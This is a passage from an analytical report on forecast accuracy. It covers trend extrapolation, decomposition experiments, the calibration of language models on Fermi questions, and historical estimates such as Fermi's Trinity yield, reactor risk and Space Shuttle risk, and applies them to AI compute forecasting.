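Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with a K of roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. A 20-year forecast from a five-year record therefore has a typical error of about 7.6 years' worth of progress, or nearly 11 if the squared error is doubled to match the hindcasts. Even with the smaller error, the 90% interval for average growth over the 20 years runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 times the estimate. That is close to the factor of 2 in the illustrative example. The comparison is loose because these records are of costs, and training compute also depends on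 how much developers decide to spend.

Using data up to 2013, when solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies roughly $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. This is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but it is a single case, and the forecast drew on 33 years of data.

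Later tests have mostly supported extrapolation without making it more precise. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested experience curves on past data for 51 products. These curves assume that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Even when given the true future production, which no real forecaster would have, the curves did only about as well as a simple time trend, because production usually grew at a steady exponential rate.

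*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert judgement with trend models, using past forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges captured those costs better. But almost every technology improved faster than any of the methods had forecast. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at long horizons, so there is no standard correction to apply. In the study's forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

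### When growth has to slow

No trend in spending or power use can outgrow the economy forever. If growth is g₁ for the first T years and g₂ afterwards, and the milestone has not arrived by then, the wait becomes

T + (gap − g₁T) ÷ g₂

In the table below, growth starts at the illustrative 0.556 OOM a year and halves after five years.

| Gap | Wait at constant growth | Wait if growth halves after 5 years | Delay |
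|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOM | 7 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| 8 OOM | 14 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| 12 OOM | 22 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 18 OOM | 32 years | 60 years | 27 years |

A slowdown hardly changes the forecast of someone who thinks the milestone is close, but it adds decades for someone who thinks it is far away. Errors in the requirement also shift the date more, because each OOM takes 3.6 years after the slowdown instead of 1.8. As a result, the interval due to uncertainty about the gap alone widens from 14–32 years to 24–60.

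Splitting a trend into its factors can show a coming slowdown that extrapolating the total would miss. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for the cost of wind power. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

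Training run length is a similar case. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If a third of the growth in the illustrative example disappeared at once, the 12 OOM gap would take 32 years to close instead of 21.6. Developers could offset the loss by using more chips, but that would further strain budgets and power supplies.

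Spending also has a limit. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute in the largest run grows by 0.7 OOM a year until developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips they use for it, and then by 0.4 OOM a year. The average is 0.5, so the 4 OOM take eight years. At a constant 0.7, they would take under six.

A compute slowdown could also hold back algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this in their forecast of the time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of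 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they explicitly exclude the case in which AI systems do enough of the research to speed it up without more compute. Davidson's full model includes AI automating research, which cuts the time to close the 4 OOM gap from about 12 years with human investment alone to about 5. A forecaster who allows for slowdowns but not for this AI-driven speedup will put too much probability on late dates.

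Finding the level at which growth stops is harder still. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) examines technologies whose growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It finds that standard methods of fitting such a curve tend to put the ceiling too low, even when 30% of the curve is already visible, and that the estimates vary widely. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method, which uses what the growth curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, have in common. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of 2, even decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its final level. Because all 120 technologies had matured, the test can't show how well the method works on technologies that fail early. Even with this method, the 90% interval for solar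 power's yearly output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

Forecasters disagree about when growth in AI compute will slow. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that exponential growth can probably continue until 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that limits on chip manufacturing will cut the growth of the world's total AI compute from 3.4 times a year historically to 1.25 times by 2031. If compute for the largest training run slowed in the same way and algorithms did not improve, underestimating the compute requirement by 1 OOM would make the forecast date about 10 years too early at the 2031 growth rate, compared with 1.9 years at the historical rate.

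## Do people and AI models estimate better when they split a question into factors?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people guess the parts of a question well enough for splitting it to improve the final estimate. They have mostly used general-knowledge questions whose answers they could look up.

### What happened when people got a formula

For *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 Wharton business school students up to five questions each. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. A random half of each class guessed the total, and the other half estimated its factors: the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of packs that were colour. Two of the researchers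 and a colleague had written the breakdowns without knowing the true answers.

The researchers ran the test on three groups of about 50 students, which gave 13 comparisons. Splitting was more accurate in 11, tied in one and slightly less accurate in one, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. Splitting helped more on harder questions. Direct guesses at the number of American families had a median error ratio of 1.3 or 1.4, and splitting barely improved on that. For tobacco production, 64% of the direct guesses missed by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split estimates.

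The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent to a radio contest. Splitting it into factors cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, so students given the formula were still typically off by a factor of more than 100. The true number was 66.5 million. The original article misprinted it as 66.5 billion, which would be more than 10,000 cards for every resident of the area, and MacGregor and Armstrong later noted that other papers had repeated the figure without questioning it.

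Each comparison had only about 25 students on each side, so the individual numbers are unreliable. For example, the median error ratio for direct guesses about tobacco was 103 in one group and 9 in another.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988, with 16 problems such as the value of the cars the United States had imported the year before. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed both studies in 1994 because they suspected that splitting helps only with very large numbers that people know poorly. On the six problems in the 1988 data that fitted this description, splitting cut the median error ratio from 99 to 3. On five problems with smaller, better-known answers, such as the number of physicians, it raised the error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The reanalysis left out the other five problems because they fitted neither group. In the 1975 data, splitting cut the error ratio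 from 18 to 5.7 on three problems with large answers and from 5.4 to 2.3 on one with a smaller answer.

The figure of 99 is the error of a whole group's average guess. Averaging removes most of the scatter between people, so an error that large means most of the group erred in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have no feel for very large numbers and replace them with numbers that sound more reasonable.

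They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned each person to guess directly or to fill in a breakdown, and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 problems. The table gives the geometric mean of the individual error ratios.

| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
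| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
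| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting gave more accurate estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to be statistically significant. It gave less accurate estimates for three of the four small ones, but only the Argentine difference was significant. When errors are averaged in OOM, splitting cut the typical error ratio on the large quantities from 27 to 5.8, a 4.7-fold improvement, and roughly doubled it on the small ones, from 3.3 to 6.5. MacGregor and Armstrong call the improvement on the large quantities about 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios, which exaggerates the gain.

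The split estimates were wrong by a factor of about 6 for both large and small quantities. The direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 3.3 for the small quantities and 27 for the large ones. This evidence suggests that splitting a question gives fairly constant, mediocre accuracy, which is much better than a very poor direct guess but worse than a decent one.

### Car accidents and Argentine immigrants

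The true number of car accidents was 24.1 million a year, but the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million. People broadly agreed with one another, and nearly all guessed far too low. When people split the question into factors, the middle half of their estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, which includes the true figure.

The reported error ratio of 1.9 for the split estimates is inconsistent with that range. A quarter of the estimates were 1.2 million or less, which is at least 20 times too low, and another quarter were at least 2.6 times too high. Those two quarters alone would make the geometric mean of the error ratios at least 2.7. Either figure would be a very large improvement on 93.

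On the question about Argentine immigrants, the direct guesses were already fairly good. Their middle half ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which included the true value of 2,800. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. Each part was as uncertain as the total, but if the errors had been independent, it would have taken between four and five such parts to produce so wide a spread. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the errors were not independent.

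At least three quarters of the split estimates were also too high, which points to a shared upward bias as well as scatter. The breakdown included the US population, which is about 100,000 times larger than the answer, so people had to multiply it by very small fractions. Their median guess at the population was off by a factor of 2, so most of the error ratio of 47 must have come from the other parts.

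### When to split

MacGregor and Armstrong turned these results into a procedure for deciding when to split a question. The analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity or how accurate they expect to be. If they feel unsure, about 20 people guess it directly. Splitting becomes an option if the top quarter of their guesses averages seven digits or more. The analyst then splits the question only if the direct guesses are more spread out than the guesses for the parts and the recombined estimates.

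That last step would have rejected the procedure's best case, the question about car accidents. The middle half of the direct guesses spanned 1.18 OOM, against 1.72 for the split estimates, so the rule favours the direct guess, which was wrong by a factor of 93. Scatter measures how much people disagree, so it doesn't show whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

The seven-digit threshold is also not firm. MacGregor and Armstrong first set it at eight digits and lowered it after reanalysing the older studies. Without that change, the area of the United States, one of their three significant gains, would not have counted as large. They also acknowledge that the choice of units is a problem. For example, 10³² FLOP is far above the threshold, but the same requirement stated as a multiple of today's largest training run is about 200,000, which has only six digits.

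MacGregor's later guide, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or more, and for quantities in an unfamiliar unit. A compute requirement for transformative AI fits both descriptions. The experiments suggest that a direct guess at such a number would be very inaccurate, but that splitting it helps only if the forecaster knows the parts better than the whole.

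### How far the experiments carry over

The participants in these studies could draw on everyday knowledge for most of the factors, such as roughly how many people live in a family and how many families own a camera. A forecaster who estimates the FLOP needed for transformative AI has no such experience.

The experimenters also mostly supplied the formulas, whereas real forecasters have to find the right factors themselves. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who had to devise their own breakdown with 11 who received one. Those who devised their own did worse on both questions, though with so few people the differences were not significant.

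Every question also had a definite answer at the time, so the studies couldn't test for errors caused by a trend changing or someone inventing a different way to reach the goal.

There is little later work. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1993 study by Hora, Dodd and Hora in which splitting beat direct guesses for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, points out that researchers have rarely compared forecasters who split a question with a control group that forecast the whole. In the exceptions it lists, forecasters separated a time series into trend, seasonal and random components, or estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. Splitting helped in both, but neither task involved multiplying uncertain factors.

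*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions with probabilities. Students who first considered a related event and gave a probability for each case were more accurate and more consistent on a second attempt than those who answered directly. A forecast that multiplies several quantities has more possible sources of error than these estimates.

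### Does splitting make people's confidence more accurate?

Most of these experiments measured how close the answers came to the truth. They didn't ask for 90% intervals, so they can't test calibration.

The 1994 study came closest, by asking people for the chance that their answer lay within 10% of the true value. People who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. People who split the question expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Both groups therefore expected about 3.6 times as many close answers as they got. MacGregor and Armstrong count the narrower gap for split estimates, 23.6 percentage points compared with 28, as a modest reduction in overconfidence. It narrowed because people were less confident after working through the parts, even though their rate of close answers fell slightly.

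The programmers mentioned earlier, who did give full distributions, also stayed overconfident after splitting their projects. Both results are a reason not to narrow an error bar just because the estimate is more detailed.

### Language models on Fermi questions

Language models can answer thousands of Fermi questions in a day, so researchers can measure their errors far more precisely than those of a few dozen students. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 downloadable models, all small compared with those of the leading laboratories. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers were right to the nearest order of magnitude, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

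All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at around 2 million. This pattern resembles the pull towards reasonable-sounding numbers that MacGregor and Armstrong proposed for people. It accounts for only about a sixth of the error that a model repeats each time it answers the same question.

That repeated error was about 90% of the total, so averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from taking the median of many answers on tasks such as guessing the number of objects in a container. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a sizeable gain on those questions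 for one model out of 14. Forecasts that share a method have the same weakness, because their agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested whether telling models to split a question into factors improves their estimates. Their first prompt asked for a step-by-step estimate. A revised prompt told the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, give each a round value with its unit, and keep track of the powers of ten. Across the six models tested with both prompts, the revised prompt reduced the average error from 2.53 to 2.34 OOM, counting any error above 5 OOM as 5. The three weakest models improved by 0.2 to 0.4 OOM, while the other three models' gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

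However, this is a poor test of splitting. Both prompts required the models to write their final answer before their reasoning, and the researchers had switched off the models' separate thinking mode, so the written factors couldn't have produced the answer.

In another condition, the models listed factors and a calculator multiplied them, so the factors did determine the answer. The error rose by 0.54 OOM, and the share of answers off by more than 100 times went from 51.5% to 66.9%. Giving the models a list of correct reference values, such as the world's population, made the estimates even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors. Correct arithmetic doesn't fix badly chosen factors, and the product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuitive guess. The result may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger and reason at length before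 they answer.

### How often a model's interval contains the truth

Several groups have asked models for intervals and counted how many contained the right answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval using questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They tested small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

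Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often its intervals contained the answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. One sample question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer listed is 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 mm across, so the correct answer is more than 3 × 10¹⁴. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in the separate question set they used as possibly wrong. Errors at that rate couldn't explain why a third of the 99% intervals missed.

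*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. It let models search a collection of older news articles before answering.

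| Test | Type of question | Stated confidence | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numerical forecasts | 90% | 62% to 79% |

The questions differ too much to rank the tests, but in all of them every model was right less often than its stated confidence implied. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also found that the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow range was not a good sign that the model knew the answer.

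Better models seem less overconfident. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% coverage. Models released since those tests in April 2026 may do better. The effect of longer reasoning, which gives a model more room to split a question, is less clear. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit, while in QuantSightBench it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but didn't change GPT-5.1's.

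In QuantSightBench, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. People also had the most trouble with large quantities, which are the kind that compute forecasts involve. None of these tests compared intervals from split estimates with intervals from direct ones, so they don't show whether splitting would have narrowed the gap.

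Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both used a statistical correction to make the intervals contain the true answer about as often as their stated confidence implied. They measured how far the intervals missed on some questions with known answers, then widened the intervals on the remaining questions to match. The correction works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and forecasters have no comparable questions with known answers for the compute that transformative AI needs.

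## How accurate are multiplied estimates in physics and engineering?

Physicists and engineers make estimates by multiplying uncertain factors, and the true values are now known for many of these estimates. Comparing the two shows how large the errors were and how often the stated ranges contained the true value.

### Fermi's pieces of paper

On 16 July 1945, Fermi watched the first nuclear bomb test, code-named Trinity, from about ten miles away in the New Mexico desert. His memo, *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945* (Atomic Archive), describes how he dropped small pieces of paper from a height of six feet as the blast wave passed, about 40 seconds after the explosion. The wave shifted them by about 2½ metres, and from this he estimated that the blast was equal to 10,000 tons of TNT.

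He left no working. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs how he could have done it:

1. The paper moved with the air, so its shift gives the air's peak speed. If the outward-blowing part of the wave was about 500 metres thick, the speed was 3.4 metres per second.
2. Air moving like that in a half-shell 16 km in radius carries about 1.5 kilotons of energy.
3. According to the theory of the time, about 15% of the bomb's energy would still be in the blast wave at that distance. Dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives 10 kilotons.

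The blast energy depends on the square of the shift, so reading 3 metres instead of 2½ would have raised the answer by 44%. The 15% is the weakest factor. A 1947 Los Alamos report includes a computer calculation that implies 1.6%, which would have made the answer an impossible 90 kilotons. Katz can't tell whether the calculation existed in time for the test. If it did, Fermi either didn't know about it or wisely preferred the theory.

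The official yield is 21 kilotons, which gives Fermi an error ratio of 2.1. Los Alamos chemists originally put the yield at 18 kilotons by comparing the fission products in the debris with the unburned plutonium. This method is better than most because it uses a ratio, so the chemists didn't need to know what share of the debris they had collected, as long as both materials had settled in the same proportions. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with modern instruments on 13 samples of the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. They got 24.8 ± 2 kilotons, which raises Fermi's error ratio to 2.5. Katz regards Fermi's figure as a lower bound because some of the bomb's energy escaped as radiation and never entered the blast.

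The original chemists put their uncertainty at about 20%, or 3.6 kilotons. The modern value is almost two of those standard deviations above their estimate.

### Why famous successes are weak evidence

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) counts hundreds of experiments at Trinity and calls Fermi's perhaps the most famous. People retell it because it was simple and came out close. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British team, made a less well-known estimate by eye that day. *Initial Report by Sir James Chadwick* (1945) estimates from the fireball's brightness that the yield was more than 1,000 tons and possibly several thousand. According to *The Trinity Test*, the true yield was four times what had been predicted. The scientists had run a betting pool with entries from zero to 45,000 tons. Isidor Rabi won it with 18,000, reportedly because he arrived late and that was the only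 number left.

With so many guesses, some were bound to be accurate. A fair test would choose which estimates to count before anyone knew the answers, and nobody has done that for the classic Fermi stories.

An estimate can also be close when its factors are badly wrong. In 1995 two physicists estimated Trinity's yield at 13 kilotons from the radioactive caesium in a piece of the glass. They divided the amount of caesium in the sample by the caesium produced per fission and by the share of all the caesium that the sample held. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, found both of these numbers badly out of date. The glass formed within seconds, before most of the caesium existed, so the caesium per fission should be 0.69%, not 6.36%. The glass covered about 0.35 square kilometres, not 3.8, so the sample held a larger share of the caesium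 than the 1995 estimate assumed. The first number was therefore about 9 times too high and the second about 11 times too low, and the two errors almost cancelled.

Canceling errors did not make the method reliable. When another group applied it to four samples in 1997, the results varied by a factor of four and averaged 40 kilotons.

The physicist G. I. Taylor estimated the yield by a different method, using published photographs of the growing fireball. His formula multiplies the air's density by the fifth power of the fireball's radius, divides by the square of the time since the explosion, and applies a constant. The constant depends on how much pressure a given amount of heat produces in very hot air, which Taylor had to assume. *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* (2021) lists his results for four assumed values of this factor: 9.5, 16.8, 22.9 and 34 kilotons. The true yield is within this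 range, but uncertainty about that one factor makes the highest estimate 3.6 times the lowest.

### How often stated error bars fail in physics

Physicists normally report a value with a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should be more than two standard deviations from the reported value about 5% of the time.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a newer, more precise measurement of a constant such as the speed of light fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. This should happen 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened between 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the data.

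The errors also persisted. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty*, a 2008 draft by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), reproduces an earlier history of estimates of the speed of light. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the one-standard-deviation range around the recommended value did not include today's value. Such a range should miss the true value about a third of the time, but missing it for 25 years suggests that successive committees shared an error.

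Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 early measurements of particles and atomic nuclei with much more precise later ones. Between 15% and 30% of the early values were more than two standard deviations off. About 5% were more than four standard deviations off, roughly 700 times the share expected from a normal distribution. The true share is probably higher, because he excluded misses of ten or more standard deviations as likely blunders. The same pattern appeared when a laboratory remeasured the uranium in about 200 soil samples from a former weapons plant in Ohio.

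The electron's mass shows that an estimate can be accurate but badly calibrated. The value recommended in 1961 was within 0.005% of the 1990 value, but 3.3 standard deviations away from it.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) extended the comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined stated uncertainty.

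| Type of measurement | More than 2 standard deviations apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 5% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Several laboratories measuring the same thing | 35% | 12% |

The last row may be the least biased, because the laboratories knew neither the expected answer nor each other's results and so could not adjust theirs towards the consensus. In physics, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results.

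Bailey found that the gaps follow distributions close to the Cauchy, under which errors don't average out in the usual way. The tails were much lighter only in a few cases, such as physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories. The same laboratories did no better than others on chemical analyses.

Part of the explanation is how scientists calculate error bars. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that a laboratory often bases its stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series can't reveal an error that affects every observation equally. Bailey gives the example of a particle collider near Geneva, where current leaking from the rails of nearby electric trains ran through the machine and affected its measurements of a particle's mass. Nobody considered this possibility for the collider's first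 five years, and omitting it was a model error.

Scientists sometimes widen their uncertainty ranges after a surprising measurement. In 1998 the committee that recommends values for physical constants set the uncertainty on the gravitational constant at ten times its 1986 value. Physics World attributes the increase to one German measurement that differed from the accepted value by more than 40 standard deviations.

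### Energy projections did worse

Forecasts of social quantities are a closer match to AI forecasts. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US Department of Energy published projections for 1990, with low, reference and high values for each part of the energy sector. It did not say how likely the true value was to fall within each range. Shlyakhter assumed that each range was meant to contain the true value 68% of the time, which is lenient because many readers would expect a higher percentage.

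In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) fitted a curve to the errors. On that curve, almost half of the outcomes were more than two standard deviations from the reference value, and about 70% fell outside the low-to-high range, compared with the 32% that the assumption allows. These figures exclude 144 of the 544 projections, which he dropped because they missed by more than 100 standard deviations. If those count as misses, nearly 80% of the outcomes fell outside the range.

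The 1987 projections were somewhat closer to the actual values than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual values fell outside them about as often. Totals for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable than the figures for individual sectors. If the errors in the individual figures had been independent, some should have cancelled, making the totals more reliable.

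United Nations population projections for 1985 had a similar error pattern. Shlyakhter proposes widening every stated range by a factor based on the record of similar estimates. Under his formula, a 95% interval should extend about 3.8 stated standard deviations either way for physical measurements, instead of the usual 1.96, and about 8 for energy and population projections.

He tried this on a multiplied estimate, the lifetime cancer risk to children who swallow benzene in soil. The risk is the product of the benzene concentration, the amount of soil eaten, the potency of benzene and the time exposed, divided by body weight. Three of the factors are lognormal, each uncertain by a factor of 3 to 4 either way. The table shows the 95th percentile of the risk implied by his inputs and fitted curves.

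| How far the stated uncertainties are trusted | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| Completely | about 8 |
| As much as those in physical measurements deserve | about 50 |
| As much as those in energy projections deserve | about 3,000 |

The middle value is close to the product of all the factors' 95th percentiles, which is far too cautious an upper limit when the stated ranges are right. Shlyakhter calls the match a coincidence. The last row depends on the assumption that forecasters of soil contamination are as overconfident as forecasters of energy demand, but it shows that a product's upper limit means little without a track record to support it.

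### Reactor accidents

Engineers can't estimate the risk of a rare disaster by counting past ones, because there are too few. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, listed the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and the safety systems that would then have to work. It estimated the frequency of each accident sequence by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability that each system failed. Adding up the sequences gave a median of one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, with an upper bound of about one per 3,000.

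The main difficulty was that one cause, such as a fire or a maintenance error, can disable several systems at once. If two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. If they always fail together, it equals the smaller of the two probabilities. Rasmussen's team often took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is a reasonable guess but not evidence about how often systems fail together.

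In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method of tracing accident sequences but couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the error bands were greatly understated, citing poor data, the treatment of shared causes and questionable statistics. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

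That accident started with a minor fault and a small coolant leak, and operators made it worse. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, so the decomposition had pointed engineers to the right weaknesses even if the total was wrong.

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The median estimate implies 0.7 core melts over that time, but there were three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the median rate. If the median had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Five reactors melted in total, because one tsunami disabled three at Fukushima. Counting reactors instead of accidents puts the rate slightly above the study's upper bound.

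The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Without Chernobyl, the chance of the remaining two accidents rises to about one in six. On this record, the central estimate was probably several times too low, a modest error for such a rare event, and the true value was near the edge of the stated range or outside it.

Estimating from operating experience instead doesn't guarantee a better answer. In 1982 Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, including Three Mile Island, and estimated one case of severe core damage per 220 to 590 reactor-years. Even at the lower rate, America should have had at least six more such accidents since then, but it has had none. Safety reforms after 1979 explain some of the gap, but the industry had already objected that the estimate was much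 too high.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle program lost its first Shuttle on its 25th flight, when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss was. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

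One source of the managers' figure was a document that gave a failure probability for almost every part of the engine, such as 1 in 10 million for a certain pipe bursting. Feynman concluded that someone had started with the total of 1 in 100,000 and chosen the parts' probabilities to add up to it.

A cruder estimate came from the launch range's safety officer, who had looked at about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or one in 24. Many of the failures came on early flights of new designs. Feynman thought that mature rockets and special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

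Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the orbiter, the second in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on re-entry. That is about one loss in 68 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, that chance would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to determine the rate precisely, and they are compatible with an average risk from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 400.

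Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used a detailed model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the flights up to *Challenger* and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The analysts already knew about both losses, so these estimates don't test how well the model forecasts. The early figure may also be too pessimistic, because at 1 in 10 the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is only 8%. If it is roughly right, even the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of ten.

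### What the better cases had in common

The most accurate estimates used a formula that nobody seriously disputed and factors measured for other purposes. They could also be checked soon afterwards and by a second method. The table applies these conditions to the cases above and to two kinds of AI estimate.

| Estimate | Settled formula | Factors measured separately | Early feedback | Second route |
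|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi on Trinity | Yes | In part | Yes, within weeks | Debris, photographs |
| Reactor core melts | Only if the list of sequences is complete | Some component failure rates | No, decades | Accident record |
| NASA managers on the Shuttle | No | No | Little, since 24 flights succeeded | Older rockets, which they disregarded |
| Training compute of a known AI system | Yes | Usually | Often | Often |
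| Date of transformative AI | Disputed | Only on the supply side | None until it arrives | Other forecasts, with some of the same assumptions |

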